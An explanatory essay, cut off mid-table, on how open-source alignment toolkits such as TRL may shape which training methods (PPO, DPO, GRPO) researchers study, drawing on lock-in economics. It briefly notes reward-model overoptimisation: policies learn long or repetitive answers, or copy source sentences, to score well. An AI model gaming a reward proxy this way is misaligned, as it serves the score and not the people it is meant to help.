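# How shared open-source alignment toolkits shape which alignment methods get studied

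## Alignment training methods and the toolkits that run them

Alignment training is the stage of building a language model in which developers shape its behavior, such as which requests it carries out or refuses and how long and frank its answers are. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. After pretraining alone, a model mostly just continues text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the example of a model that, given the question "What is the capital of France?", continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

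Researchers who study alignment training seldom write all the code themselves. They use a toolkit, a shared software library that carries out a research procedure and comes with defaults, examples and documentation. If one method takes five lines of code to run and another takes a month to build, researchers may study the first more, whatever its merits. This suspicion is strongest about one method, in which an algorithm called PPO trains a language model against a second model that imitates human judgement. To judge whether toolkits kept researchers using this method, readers need to know what it involves, what its rivals leave out, and how much of the work a toolkit handles.

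### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. OpenAI's InstructGPT set the usual three-stage pattern in 2022.

The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples, most of them written by people. Imitation has two limits, according to Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), whose statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* shares its main title with Lambert's book. Good answers are expensive to write, and for qualities such as politeness or harmlessness there is often no single correct answer to copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better.

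The second stage turns such comparisons into a score. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements on answers from 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the person comparing them preferred the second. From many such pairs, developers train a reward model, usually a language model whose output layer they have replaced with one that gives a single number. Call that number $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, links the scores to the choices:

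$$P(y^{+}\succ y^{-}\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y^{+}$ is the preferred answer, $y^{-}$ the rejected one, and $P$ the probability that a person prefers $y^{+}$. The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RM}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

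If the reward model scores both answers equally, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If it scores the preferred answer two points higher, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Only the difference matters, so adding 100 to every score would change nothing. The formula also assumes that everyone who compared answers shares one scale of preference, but Liu and colleagues stress that people often do not.

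In the third stage the language model writes answers and training pushes it toward those that score well:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big)$$

The policy $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$. $D$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the KL penalty. Because the reward model only approximates human judgement, a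 policy trained without the penalty can learn to give long or repetitive answers that score highly but that people dislike.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, is the algorithm that InstructGPT used to pursue this objective. It runs in a loop. The policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. A further network, the value model, predicts at each token what the final score will be, and the gap between outcome and prediction is the advantage $A$, a measure of how much better than expected that token turned out. PPO then maximises

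$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a\mid s)}$$

where $a$ is a token, $s$ the text before it, and $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ the policy as it was when it wrote the answers. The clip function holds $\rho$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a common setting, a good token that has already become 20 percent more likely earns nothing more by becoming likelier still. That is how PPO limits the size of each update.

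### What DPO and GRPO leave out

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, starts from the fact that the objective "reward minus a KL penalty" has an exact solution. For any reward $r$, the best policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it sums over every possible answer. But one can turn the equation round and write the reward in terms of the policy:

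$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward term cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss gives a loss for the language model itself:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)$$

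DPO drops the reward model, the value model and the loop of generating and scoring new answers. It keeps the human comparisons, the reference model and the Bradley-Terry assumption. It also normally keeps supervised fine-tuning. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation page tells users to start with that step so that the compared answers resemble text the model might write.

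Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, stays closer to PPO and removes the value model. The policy writes $G$ answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward $r_i$ measured against the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The objective is PPO's clipped term averaged over the group, with the KL penalty inside the average:

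$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)$$

Suppose a model tries an arithmetic problem four times and gets it right once, earning rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

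GRPO works with a learned reward model, but developers often pair it with a verifiable reward, which is an automatic check such as comparing an answer with the known solution or running a program against tests. The check replaces both the reward model and the human comparisons used to train it. Liu and colleagues note that verifiable rewards exist only where someone can check the output objectively, and that they do not directly encode safety, helpfulness or tone. GRPO with a verifiable reward therefore cannot replace RLHF for much of what alignment researchers care about.

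### Why some methods are harder to code

Much of the difference in programming effort comes down to how many models the computer must hold at once.

| Method | Models in memory during training | Dropped from the RLHF pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with a reward model | policy, value model, reward model, reference model | nothing |
| GRPO with a reward model | policy, reward model, reference model | value model |
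| GRPO with a verifiable reward | policy, reference model | value model, reward model |
| DPO | policy, reference model | value model, reward model, sampling loop |

DPO can run with only one model loaded during training, because the answers are fixed in advance and the user can compute the reference model's probabilities before training starts. Many developers who train with verifiable rewards switch off the KL penalty, and GRPO then doesn't need a reference model during training either.

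The count understates the difficulty of PPO and GRPO, which must also generate text during training. In *OpenRLHF*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe a toolkit they built around this problem. To train a model of 7 billion parameters with PPO, they divided 16 graphics processors (GPUs) as follows: four each for the policy and the value model, two each for the reward and reference models, and four for a separate program that only generates answers. When they profiled PPO on a model of that size, generation took about 80 percent of the time. The toolkit must also send the policy's new weights to the generating program after every update. DPO doesn't generate text during training, so it fits into ordinary training code, and the core of its original implementation is four lines of Python.

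PPO also requires more know-how. Hu and colleagues list eleven tricks they built in to keep it stable, including initializing the value model with the reward model's weights and freezing the policy for the first part of training. A researcher who implements PPO from the published formula has to discover these tricks alone.

### What a toolkit contains

A training toolkit packages all of this. Its core is a set of trainers, each of which runs one method from a configuration. Each setting in the configuration has a default value, which applies unless the user chooses another. The toolkit also includes data formats, which specify what a training example may contain, support for a range of models, and example recipes. TRL is the alignment training toolkit from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. The front page of its documentation, *TRL*, also lists guides to saving memory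 and spreading work over several machines, along with connections to other software.

A toolkit's recipe for a paper can use different settings from the paper itself. *DeepSeekMath*, the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, specifies 64 answers per question and a KL coefficient of 0.04. The recipe for it in Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* uses 16 answers and a coefficient of 0.001. Those settings come from a later DeepSeek paper because, according to a mistaken comment in the recipe, *DeepSeekMath* does not specify its own. Running the recipe unchanged therefore does not repeat the original experiment.

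Engineering shortcuts can also limit users' choice of method. According to Hu and colleagues, TRL in 2024 saved memory in PPO by merging the policy and value models into one network. This prevented users from following the recommended practice of initializing the value model with the reward model's weights.

### One preference pair in a DPO trainer

The current version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documents a trainer that requires only a model and a dataset from the user and handles nearly everything else by default. One of its sample pairs has the prompt "The sky is", the chosen answer "blue." and the rejected answer "green." A user who trains on this pair is choosing to rely on someone's judgement that "blue." is the better answer.

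Each preference pair must fit a format with fields for the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, but none for how strongly the person preferred the chosen answer or who that person was. The PRISM dataset, by contrast, records the background of its 1,500 participants. The trainer splits the text into tokens and cuts off everything after the first 1,024, which matters for long documents. It uses the starting model as the reference model and computes the probability of each answer under both the reference model and the model being trained.

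At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios in the DPO loss are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-probability of "blue." has dropped by 0.5 and that of "green." by 2.5, a gap of 2.0. With the default $\beta$ of 0.1, $\sigma(0.2)=0.55$ and the loss is 0.60. The loss has fallen even though the model has become less likely to give the right answer, "blue." According to the documentation, DPO typically works by suppressing the rejected answer rather than promoting the chosen one.

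If the user had set $\beta$ to 0.5, a gap of 0.4 would have produced the same loss. A low $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move further from the reference model. An older page of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range, so the default is at the low end.

Other defaults determine the rest of the run. The trainer uses the original "sigmoid" form of the loss, processes eight pairs at a time on each device, and makes three passes through the data with a learning rate of one millionth that decreases linearly. It doesn't evaluate the model on held-out data unless the user asks for it. Users can change all of these settings. An early version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* offered two forms of the loss, and the 2026 version offers fifteen. The default $\beta$ was 0.1 in both. Experiments would be needed to show whether such settings alter published results, but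 a user can complete and report a DPO run without having looked at any of them.

### The main toolkits in 2026

Hugging Face's post *TRL v1.0* (31 March 2026) compares nine training toolkits. The table below covers the six best known: TRL; OpenRLHF; verl, which began at ByteDance; LLaMA-Factory, which lets users fine-tune models with little or no code; torchtune, from the developers of the machine learning framework PyTorch; and Tinker, a paid service from Thinking Machines Lab that runs the hardware for its users.

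| Toolkit | Preference methods | Reinforcement learning methods | Infrastructure burden | Downloads per month | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | DPO, KTO, ORPO, CPO, SimPO, IPO and others | PPO, GRPO, RLOO and others | low | 3.0 million | 17,800 |
| OpenRLHF | DPO | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++ | high | 3,600 | 9,200 |
| verl | none | PPO, GRPO, RLOO, REINFORCE++, DAPO and others | very high | 101,600 | 20,200 |
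| LLaMA-Factory | DPO, KTO, ORPO (through TRL) | PPO (through TRL) | low | 25,600 | 69,000 |
| torchtune | DPO | PPO (GRPO in development) | low | 370,900 | 5,700 |
| Tinker | building blocks only | building blocks only | low | 363,300 | 3,000 |

Most of the less familiar preference methods are variations on DPO, and the less familiar reinforcement learning methods are related to PPO and GRPO. All the toolkits except Tinker also run supervised fine-tuning. Tinker's users write the training procedure themselves from basic operations.

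Hugging Face is comparing its own product with its competitors, and the infrastructure ratings are its own judgement. Its list of methods may also have gaps. Hu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that OpenRLHF supported KTO, which learns from answers that people have individually marked good or bad, but the 2026 comparison lists only DPO for OpenRLHF. Either OpenRLHF's developers had removed KTO or Hugging Face missed it.

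PPO is the most widely available of the three main methods. Five of the six toolkits support it, compared with four for DPO and three for GRPO, although TRL now labels its PPO trainer experimental. Less common preference methods such as KTO and ORPO are available in these toolkits only through TRL's code, run directly or through LLaMA-Factory. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular fine-tuning tools, also build on TRL, and Hugging Face acknowledges that changing a default in TRL used to break things for them at once. Reinforcement learning has many alternatives. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* surveys 16 open-source libraries for it, half of which rely on Ray, a system for coordinating work across many machines.

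The last two columns rank the toolkits differently, so they don't give a clear measure of each toolkit's importance. LLaMA-Factory has almost four times as many stars as TRL but less than a hundredth of its downloads. TRL has about 170 monthly downloads per star, while OpenRLHF has about 0.4. Across the six toolkits, the rank correlation between downloads and stars is roughly −0.3, so toolkits with more stars tend, if anything, to have fewer downloads.

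The two numbers count different things. The downloads come from PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, and they include every automatic installation by a company's servers. They also include indirect installations. For example, installing LLaMA-Factory normally installs TRL too, which adds one to TRL's total. They don't include researchers who copy the source code from GitHub to alter the algorithm, which is a natural way to study one. A star is a bookmark that any GitHub user can add without running the software, and it stays until that user removes it.

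Neither number distinguishes a laboratory testing a new alignment method from a business adapting a chatbot. Hugging Face writes that TRL's full reach is hard to measure because most deployments are private. TRL's 3 million downloads show that it is installed on a great many computers, but finding out how many alignment papers use it requires checking the papers and their code.

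## Why a convenient toolkit might narrow research

Even if every alignment paper used TRL, that would not show that TRL had changed what anyone studied, because researchers might have picked the same methods without it and used it only to save work. Anyone who thinks toolkits narrow research has to explain how a library could change one researcher's choice of method, and how such choices could add up to a narrower field. Economists have debated the second question since the 1980s, mostly using the examples of typewriters, railways and video recorders.

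### One researcher's choice

A researcher might have to choose between two training methods. A toolkit includes a trainer for the first, which she can have running in two working days. The second looks more promising but has no public code, so she would need 30 working days to write and debug it. The experiments and write-up take another 30 days for either method, which brings the total to 32 days for the first and 60 for the second. If she wants to learn as much as possible per day of work, she should choose the second only if she expects its results to be worth at least 60/32, or about 1.9, times as much. She would therefore study the first even if she expected the second's results to be worth 50 percent more.

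Her own code may also contain a mistake that ruins the experiment. If she puts the chance of that at one in four, the better method has to be worth 2.5 times as much to justify choosing it. Setup matters less on a longer project. With 220 days of experiments instead of 30, and no risk of a ruinous bug, the better method only has to be worth about 13 percent more. So a missing trainer should affect the choice of method most on short projects, such as a student's first paper.

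The researcher is behaving sensibly, but she doesn't account for the time her code could save others. If she wrote and published it, the next person could set the method up in two days rather than 30, and ten followers would save up to 280 days between them. She would do all the work and get perhaps a few citations in return. The time needed to use a method thus depends on how many people have used it before, and small differences in who goes first could have lasting effects.

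### Arthur's model of adoption

The economist W. Brian Arthur built the standard model of this feedback. He introduced it in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), though economists usually cite the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete for adopters, who arrive one at a time in random order. Half of the adopters (type R) naturally prefer A, and the other half (type S) prefer B. Adopters choose whichever technology gives them the higher return when they arrive, and they keep it.

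| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| Type R | $a_R+r\,n_A$ | $b_R+r\,n_B$ |
| Type S | $a_S+s\,n_A$ | $b_S+s\,n_B$ |

Here $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of earlier adopters, and $r$ and $s$ are what each earlier adopter adds to the payoff. The $a$ and $b$ terms are the payoffs when nobody else has adopted anything. A type S adopter abandons B when

$$a_S+s\,n_A>b_S+s\,n_B,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad n_A-n_B>\frac{b_S-a_S}{s}$$

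Suppose that S types start with a payoff of 20 from B and 10 from A, that R types have the reverse, and that each earlier adopter of an option adds 1 to its payoff. S types prefer B by 10, so they switch to A once it leads by more than 10 adopters. With 30 earlier adopters of A and 19 of B, an S type gets 40 from A and 39 from B and chooses A. R types already prefer A, so everyone chooses A from then on, and its lead grows by one with each new adopter.

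Until that point, the lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each adoption. The online appendix *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* works this through, though its formula for the evenly balanced case swaps the two technologies' chances. If adopters stick with their natural preference in a tie, one technology wins for good when its lead reaches 11. From a level start, each has a 50 percent chance of winning, and the contest lasts 121 adoptions on average. A lead of five raises A's chance to 73 percent. If each earlier adopter added only 0.1, the winner would need a lead of 101, which would take about 10,000 adoptions on average, so a small research field might never reach it.

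Neither technology is better in this example, since R and S types want different things. Puffert's encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* reproduces a second set of payoffs, which Arthur gave to show that a bad outcome is possible. Here all adopters are alike. A's payoff starts at 10 and rises by 1 with every ten adoptions, while B's starts at 4 and rises by 3. The first adopter chooses A, and so does everyone after, because B's payoff stays at 4 while no one adopts it. If people had adopted B instead, its payoff would have matched A's after 30 adoptions. Over 100 adopters, with ten at each payoff, A yields 1,450 in total, while B would have yielded 1,750.

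Toolkits partly fit Arthur's model. A popular trainer attracts bug fixes, tutorials and people who can answer questions. But researchers choose again with each project, whereas Arthur's adopters choose once. Arthur also found that both technologies can survive if the gains from adoption level off. They probably do for software, because early users find most of the serious bugs and the ten-thousandth user adds very little.

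### QWERTY and its critics

Arthur's model shows that lock-in can happen, and David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) is the most famous attempt to find out from history whether it does. In the early 1870s Christopher Latham Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the metal typebars from jamming. By the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs were appearing that did not jam in the same way. Then touch typing arrived, and its teachers taught it on QWERTY from the start. Offices bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave new typists a reason to learn it too. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

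David named three conditions that produced this result. The parts of the system had to fit together, since typists memorized a particular keyboard layout. The system became cheaper to use as it spread. The investment was hard to reverse because typists could not easily unlearn a layout, although manufacturers could cheaply change one. Toolkits meet all three conditions to some degree. Trainers depend on particular data formats, shared use saves everyone work, and people build up habits and private code around a library. That last investment is much easier to reverse than a typist's training, though, since a programmer can learn a new trainer in days.

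David went further and argued that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, repaid its cost within ten days. This is the weakest part of the case. According to Puffert, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis showed in 1990 that the experiments were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most. The ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. Either figure is too small to make retraining the world's typists obviously worthwhile.

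QWERTY was also a good design for its first machine. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports that typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would have made neighbouring typebars strike one after the other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. This weakens the idea that QWERTY was a random accident. It doesn't settle whether typists should have kept QWERTY once machines stopped jamming, which is the question that matters for toolkits.

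Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) distinguishes three things that people were calling path dependence. In the first degree, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In the second, the choice turns out worse than some alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time. In the third, people know about a better outcome, or could find out about it, and have a feasible way to reach it, but they stay where they are.

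PPO can illustrate all three. If PPO and some rival had been equally good and the field had happened to pick PPO, that would be first-degree. A laboratory that chose PPO in 2022 could not have chosen DPO, which appeared a year later. If DPO proved better for the laboratory's purpose, the regret would be second-degree. The third degree, the only one that is lock-in in the strict sense, would require researchers to keep using PPO after good evidence that DPO served the same purpose better, even though the benefit to the whole field would have outweighed the effort and expense of switching. A researcher who keeps an old method because switching would be more trouble than it is worth, for her and for everyone else, is making the right decision and is not locked in.

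Liebowitz and Margolis think third-degree cases are rare because people can profit from a known improvement. Someone who owned technology B in Arthur's second example could pay the first adopters to take it and recover the cost from later ones. But a published training method usually has no such owner. Its inventors can't charge later users, so this remedy is weaker for research software than for video recorders. Inventors can still earn citations by releasing good code that people can run, and a company such as Hugging Face gains users by adding the method to its toolkit.

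Experiments have not settled the question. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) quotes a laboratory study by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan in which people chose repeatedly between competing platforms. In sixty runs they never got stuck on the inferior one, even when it had a large head start. Heggedal (2012), in *Ongoing quest for QWERTY*, found that this result disappears after seemingly innocent increases in some of the payoffs for failing to coordinate. It was also clear in Hossain and Morgan's laboratory which platform was worse, whereas alignment researchers often don't know which of two methods is better until someone has spent months comparing them.

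The best candidate for a third-degree case may be the very small wagons in which Britain's railways hauled coal until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports the economic historian Peter Scott's estimate that larger wagons and matching equipment would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, the law obliged railways to carry them or pay compensation, and a railway would have saved little until most of the wagons had changed. The small wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised both industries. Puffert hesitates to call even this a third-degree case, because Scott didn't work out what changing the law earlier would have cost. A missing trainer is a small obstacle by comparison, because nobody has a legal right to keep PPO in use and one person with six free weeks can write the trainer for everyone else.

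### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) makes a version of this argument about computer science. Its title refers to cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. The main example is deep neural networks, which lost out for decades. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled the required matrix multiplications badly. The field took off after researchers adopted graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

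The advantage can then work against the next idea. Capsule networks, a design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips tuned for standard networks. Hooker doesn't claim that capsule networks are the future of vision, and admits it is hard to know whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. This seriously limits the whole argument, because an idea that failed may have been either unlucky or just bad.

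Hooker's software examples are LISP and Prolog, the programming languages that dominated AI until the mid-1990s. Both suited symbolic AI, in which systems reason with logical rules. People who wanted to study neural networks mostly had to write them in lower-level languages such as C++, and good shared software for them appeared only in the 2000s. LISP and Prolog plausibly steered research towards symbolic AI, but the influence may also have run the other way. John McCarthy designed LISP for symbolic AI, so the popularity of symbolic AI helps to explain the popularity of LISP.

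Software also takes far less time and money to change. Hooker puts the development of a new chip at two to three years and $30 million to $80 million. A new trainer may take one person six weeks, and it runs on the same chips and general framework as the old one. A "software lottery", a term used in later interviews with machine learning researchers, should therefore delay good ideas by months more often than by decades. An idea could still go unstudied if nobody cares enough about it to spend six weeks building a trainer.

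Tools may influence which questions researchers think to ask, as well as how much work each method takes. In his law of the instrument (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan observed that a child with a new hammer soon finds that everything needs hammering. Applied to toolkits, this would mean that researchers never consider an unsupported method because the question it answers doesn't occur to them. The sociologist Joan Fujimura described a related pattern in cancer research, where theories and laboratory techniques spread together as "standardized packages".

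### Four claims and how to test them

People who worry that toolkits narrow research may mean any of four claims, and evidence for a weaker claim is easy to mistake for evidence for a stronger one.

| Claim | Supporting observation | Refuting observation |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost: toolkits make some methods cheaper to study | Researchers finish the same experiment much sooner with a trainer than without one | Adapting the trainer takes as long as writing the method, or coding is a trivial part of the project |
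| Unnoticed defaults: settings that nobody deliberately chose affect published results | Papers keep a default without reporting it, and another reasonable value changes the conclusion | Authors routinely check the setting, or the conclusion holds across reasonable values |
| Blind spots: researchers rarely study what the common tools don't support | Work on a method rises after inclusion in a toolkit, compared with similar methods that stayed out | Unsupported methods get as much study as similar supported ones, and inclusion makes no difference |
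| Lock-in: the field stays with a worse method | Researchers know of a better method for the same purpose and the field would gain by switching, but it doesn't switch | Researchers move soon after good evidence appears, or the old method turns out to be as good |

The first claim is close to obvious for a method as awkward as PPO, and it implies little, because a toolkit is supposed to save people six weeks. The second claim is about the quality of the comparisons rather than which ones people make, so it can be true even if researchers study every method.

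Blind spots are harder to establish than the table suggests. Maintainers have limited time and tend to add methods people already request, so a popular method will usually have a trainer even if trainers have no effect on popularity. If papers on a method were already multiplying before the toolkit added it and continued at the same rate afterwards, the toolkit followed the field. A sudden rise after the addition is better evidence that the toolkit influenced research, especially if the timing depended on something unrelated to the method's quality, such as when a volunteer was free to write the code.

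Lock-in can also go unnoticed. If no toolkit supports a method, perhaps nobody compares it with PPO, so nobody knows that the field is using something worse. Whether this counts as third-degree lock-in depends on how easily someone could have found out. Skipping a comparison that would take one team a month and benefit hundreds of others is an avoidable omission, but a comparison that would take a year and a large cluster of GPUs may not be worth running, given what people know beforehand.

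### Other reasons for a narrow field

Researchers might concentrate on a few methods for reasons that have little to do with toolkits. The simplest is that those methods work. To separate merit from convenience, someone has to compare the methods with equal effort spent on each, including tuning, and see whether the popular one still performs better.

Limited compute can also narrow which methods a group studies. PPO needs more memory than DPO, so a university group with a few GPUs may choose DPO even if a perfect PPO trainer is available. If compute is the main constraint, a group's choice of method should depend on the hardware it has, and adding a trainer should make little difference to groups that don't have the hardware to run it.

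The available data also limits which methods researchers study. Most public preference datasets record only which of two answers people chose. A method that needs to know how strongly people preferred an answer, or why, has little to train on, even if a toolkit supports it. If missing data is what holds such a method back, a new dataset should lead to much more research on it, where a new trainer did not. The effects of data and toolkits can be hard to distinguish, because people who collect data often store it in the format that existing trainers accept.

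Finally, researchers imitate leading laboratories. OpenAI's use of PPO and DeepSeek's use of GRPO would have drawn attention without any help from Hugging Face, and toolkit maintainers read the same papers as everyone else. Imitation would raise interest in a method when a famous laboratory publishes, whereas a toolkit would raise it when the code becomes easy to use. These effects can't be distinguished when the code follows the paper within days. They are easier to separate for methods from little-known groups that received good trainers, and for methods from famous laboratories that went months without one.

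## The record of PPO, DPO and GRPO in the training toolkits

Each of the main methods first appeared in a paper, and TRL's developers added it afterwards. This record mostly doesn't fit the view that toolkits tied alignment researchers to a reward model and PPO. If they had, one would expect TRL's developers to have promoted PPO before researchers took it up, or to have been slow to add its rivals.

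| Method | Paper | In TRL | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with PPO | September 2019 | by March 2020 | about six months at most |
| DPO | May 2023 | by early August 2023 | about ten weeks |
| RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO | February 2024 | June 2024 | under four months |
| GRPO | February 2024 | January 2025 | about eleven months |

Only GRPO waited long, and TRL already had a close substitute for it by then.

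### OpenAI's code and the first toolkits

OpenAI chose PPO before any of today's toolkits existed. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter language model on human judgements. Summarization took 60,000 of these judgements, but the model learned to copy whole sentences from the source, because OpenAI had asked people only to check accuracy and they preferred copied sentences. OpenAI released public code with the research paper (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) and has since archived the code.

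TRL's first commit followed within about six months. In an older README, Hugging Face credited Ziegler and colleagues' paper and code. In the library's citation file, von Werra, Belkada and colleagues describe TRL as a way to train language models with PPO. The earliest article about RLHF that Hugging Face lists in TRL's documentation dates from 9 December 2022, nine days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. By then, TRL's PPO code had been publicly available for more than two years, so ChatGPT is a better explanation for the surge of interest than the code.

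Other toolkits appeared around the same time. In 2022, the Allen Institute for AI released RL4LMs and the open-source group CarperAI released trlX. Microsoft released DeepSpeed-Chat in April 2023 to reproduce InstructGPT's three stages. PPO was the main method in all three toolkits, but RL4LMs also included three other reinforcement learning algorithms, and trlX included ILQL, which learns from a fixed dataset. Researchers who disliked PPO in early 2023 could have tried these four algorithms without implementing them. None of the four has a trainer in TRL today.

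### DPO arrives

Rafailov and colleagues published DPO on 29 May 2023. TRL added a trainer for it in release v0.5.0, and Hugging Face published a guide to the trainer on 8 August. GitHub numbers proposed changes in order. The DPO trainer is number 416 and most other changes in that release are above 500, so a contributor had started on it well before the release. According to the older README, the trainer builds on the DPO inventors' code.

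TRL's developers then led the field away from PPO, in the clearest case of a toolkit's developers setting its direction. In October 2023 Hugging Face released Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot it had trained with DPO, which became one of the best-known early demonstrations of the method. Seven of the nine authors listed in TRL's citation file also worked on Zephyr.

By 2024 the complaint about toolkits had almost reversed. In the *RLHF roundup* in his newsletter Interconnects, former TRL contributor Nathan Lambert noted that TRL had seven loss functions for DPO alone, with more on the way. He also reported that some prominent friends in the field considered the open tools for large-scale RLHF largely broken. If convenience was narrowing open research at that point, it was probably steering it toward variations on DPO.

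### Did language models need PPO?

The strongest criticism of PPO came from researchers who wanted to keep reinforcement learning. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) argues that most of PPO's components solve problems that language models don't have. Sara Hooker, who wrote *The Hardware Lottery*, is a co-author, and the paper opens with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's version of the law of the instrument.

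PPO's designers had in mind agents that start out behaving randomly, where one oversized update can ruin training. After supervised fine-tuning, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected large, destructive updates to be rare. In their runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5 percent of the time on average, and removing it did not make training worse.

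They made a similar case against the value model. PPO's $\lambda$ setting controls how much it relies on the value model's predictions instead of the reward the answer actually receives. Training worked best with $\lambda$ at 1, which relies on the actual reward, and worsened steadily as they lowered $\lambda$. They also saw no reason to treat every token as a separate decision, since the reward model scores only complete answers.

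Their alternative was REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It raises or lowers the probability of a whole answer according to how far its reward exceeds a baseline, such as the average reward so far. RLOO, or REINFORCE leave-one-out, which other researchers had proposed in 2019, writes $k$ answers to each prompt and compares each with the average of the rest:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

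Here $R_i$ is the reward for answer $i$ minus the KL penalty. If four answers receive 1, 0, 0 and 0, the right one has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33, calculated without a value model.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on two models, Pythia and Llama, each with about 7 billion parameters. They used two datasets. One had 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, and the other, from Anthropic, had 112,000 comparisons of chatbot answers. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's output with a reference answer from the dataset. The table gives the percentage of times GPT-4 preferred the model's output.

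| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
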